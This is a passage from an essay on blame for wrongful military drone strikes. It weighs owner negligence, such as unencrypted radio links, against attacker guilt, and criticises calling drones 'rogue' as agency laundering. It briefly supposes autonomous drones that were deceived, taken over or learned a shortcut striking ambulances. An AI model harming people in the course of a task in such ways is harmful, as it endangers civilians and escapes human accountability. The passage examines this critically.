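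Poor security leaves some blame with the drone's owner without reducing the attacker's guilt. A pharmacist who leaves morphine in an unlocked cupboard is at fault when a thief takes it, but that does not excuse the thief. Officials who bought drones with an unencrypted radio link are in the pharmacist's position. The table has no column for them, but they bear much of the owner's share of the blame in the deceived, planted-fault and taken-over versions, because they wrote the security requirements and chose the suppliers. The commander who launched the drone with the equipment available usually had no say in either.

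Calling the drone "rogue" does not change any entry in the table, even in the learned-shortcut version, where the word fits best. In the ordered version, a commander who told reporters that the drone had gone rogue would be lying. The philosopher Alan Rubel and his colleagues call this "agency laundering", which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) explains as distancing oneself from a suspect action by blaming the algorithm. If the word is accurate, nobody intended the strike, which rules out crimes that require intent. It is still no defence to a charge of carelessness, and it does not help the colonel who launched a fourth drone after three had hit ambulances in convoys.
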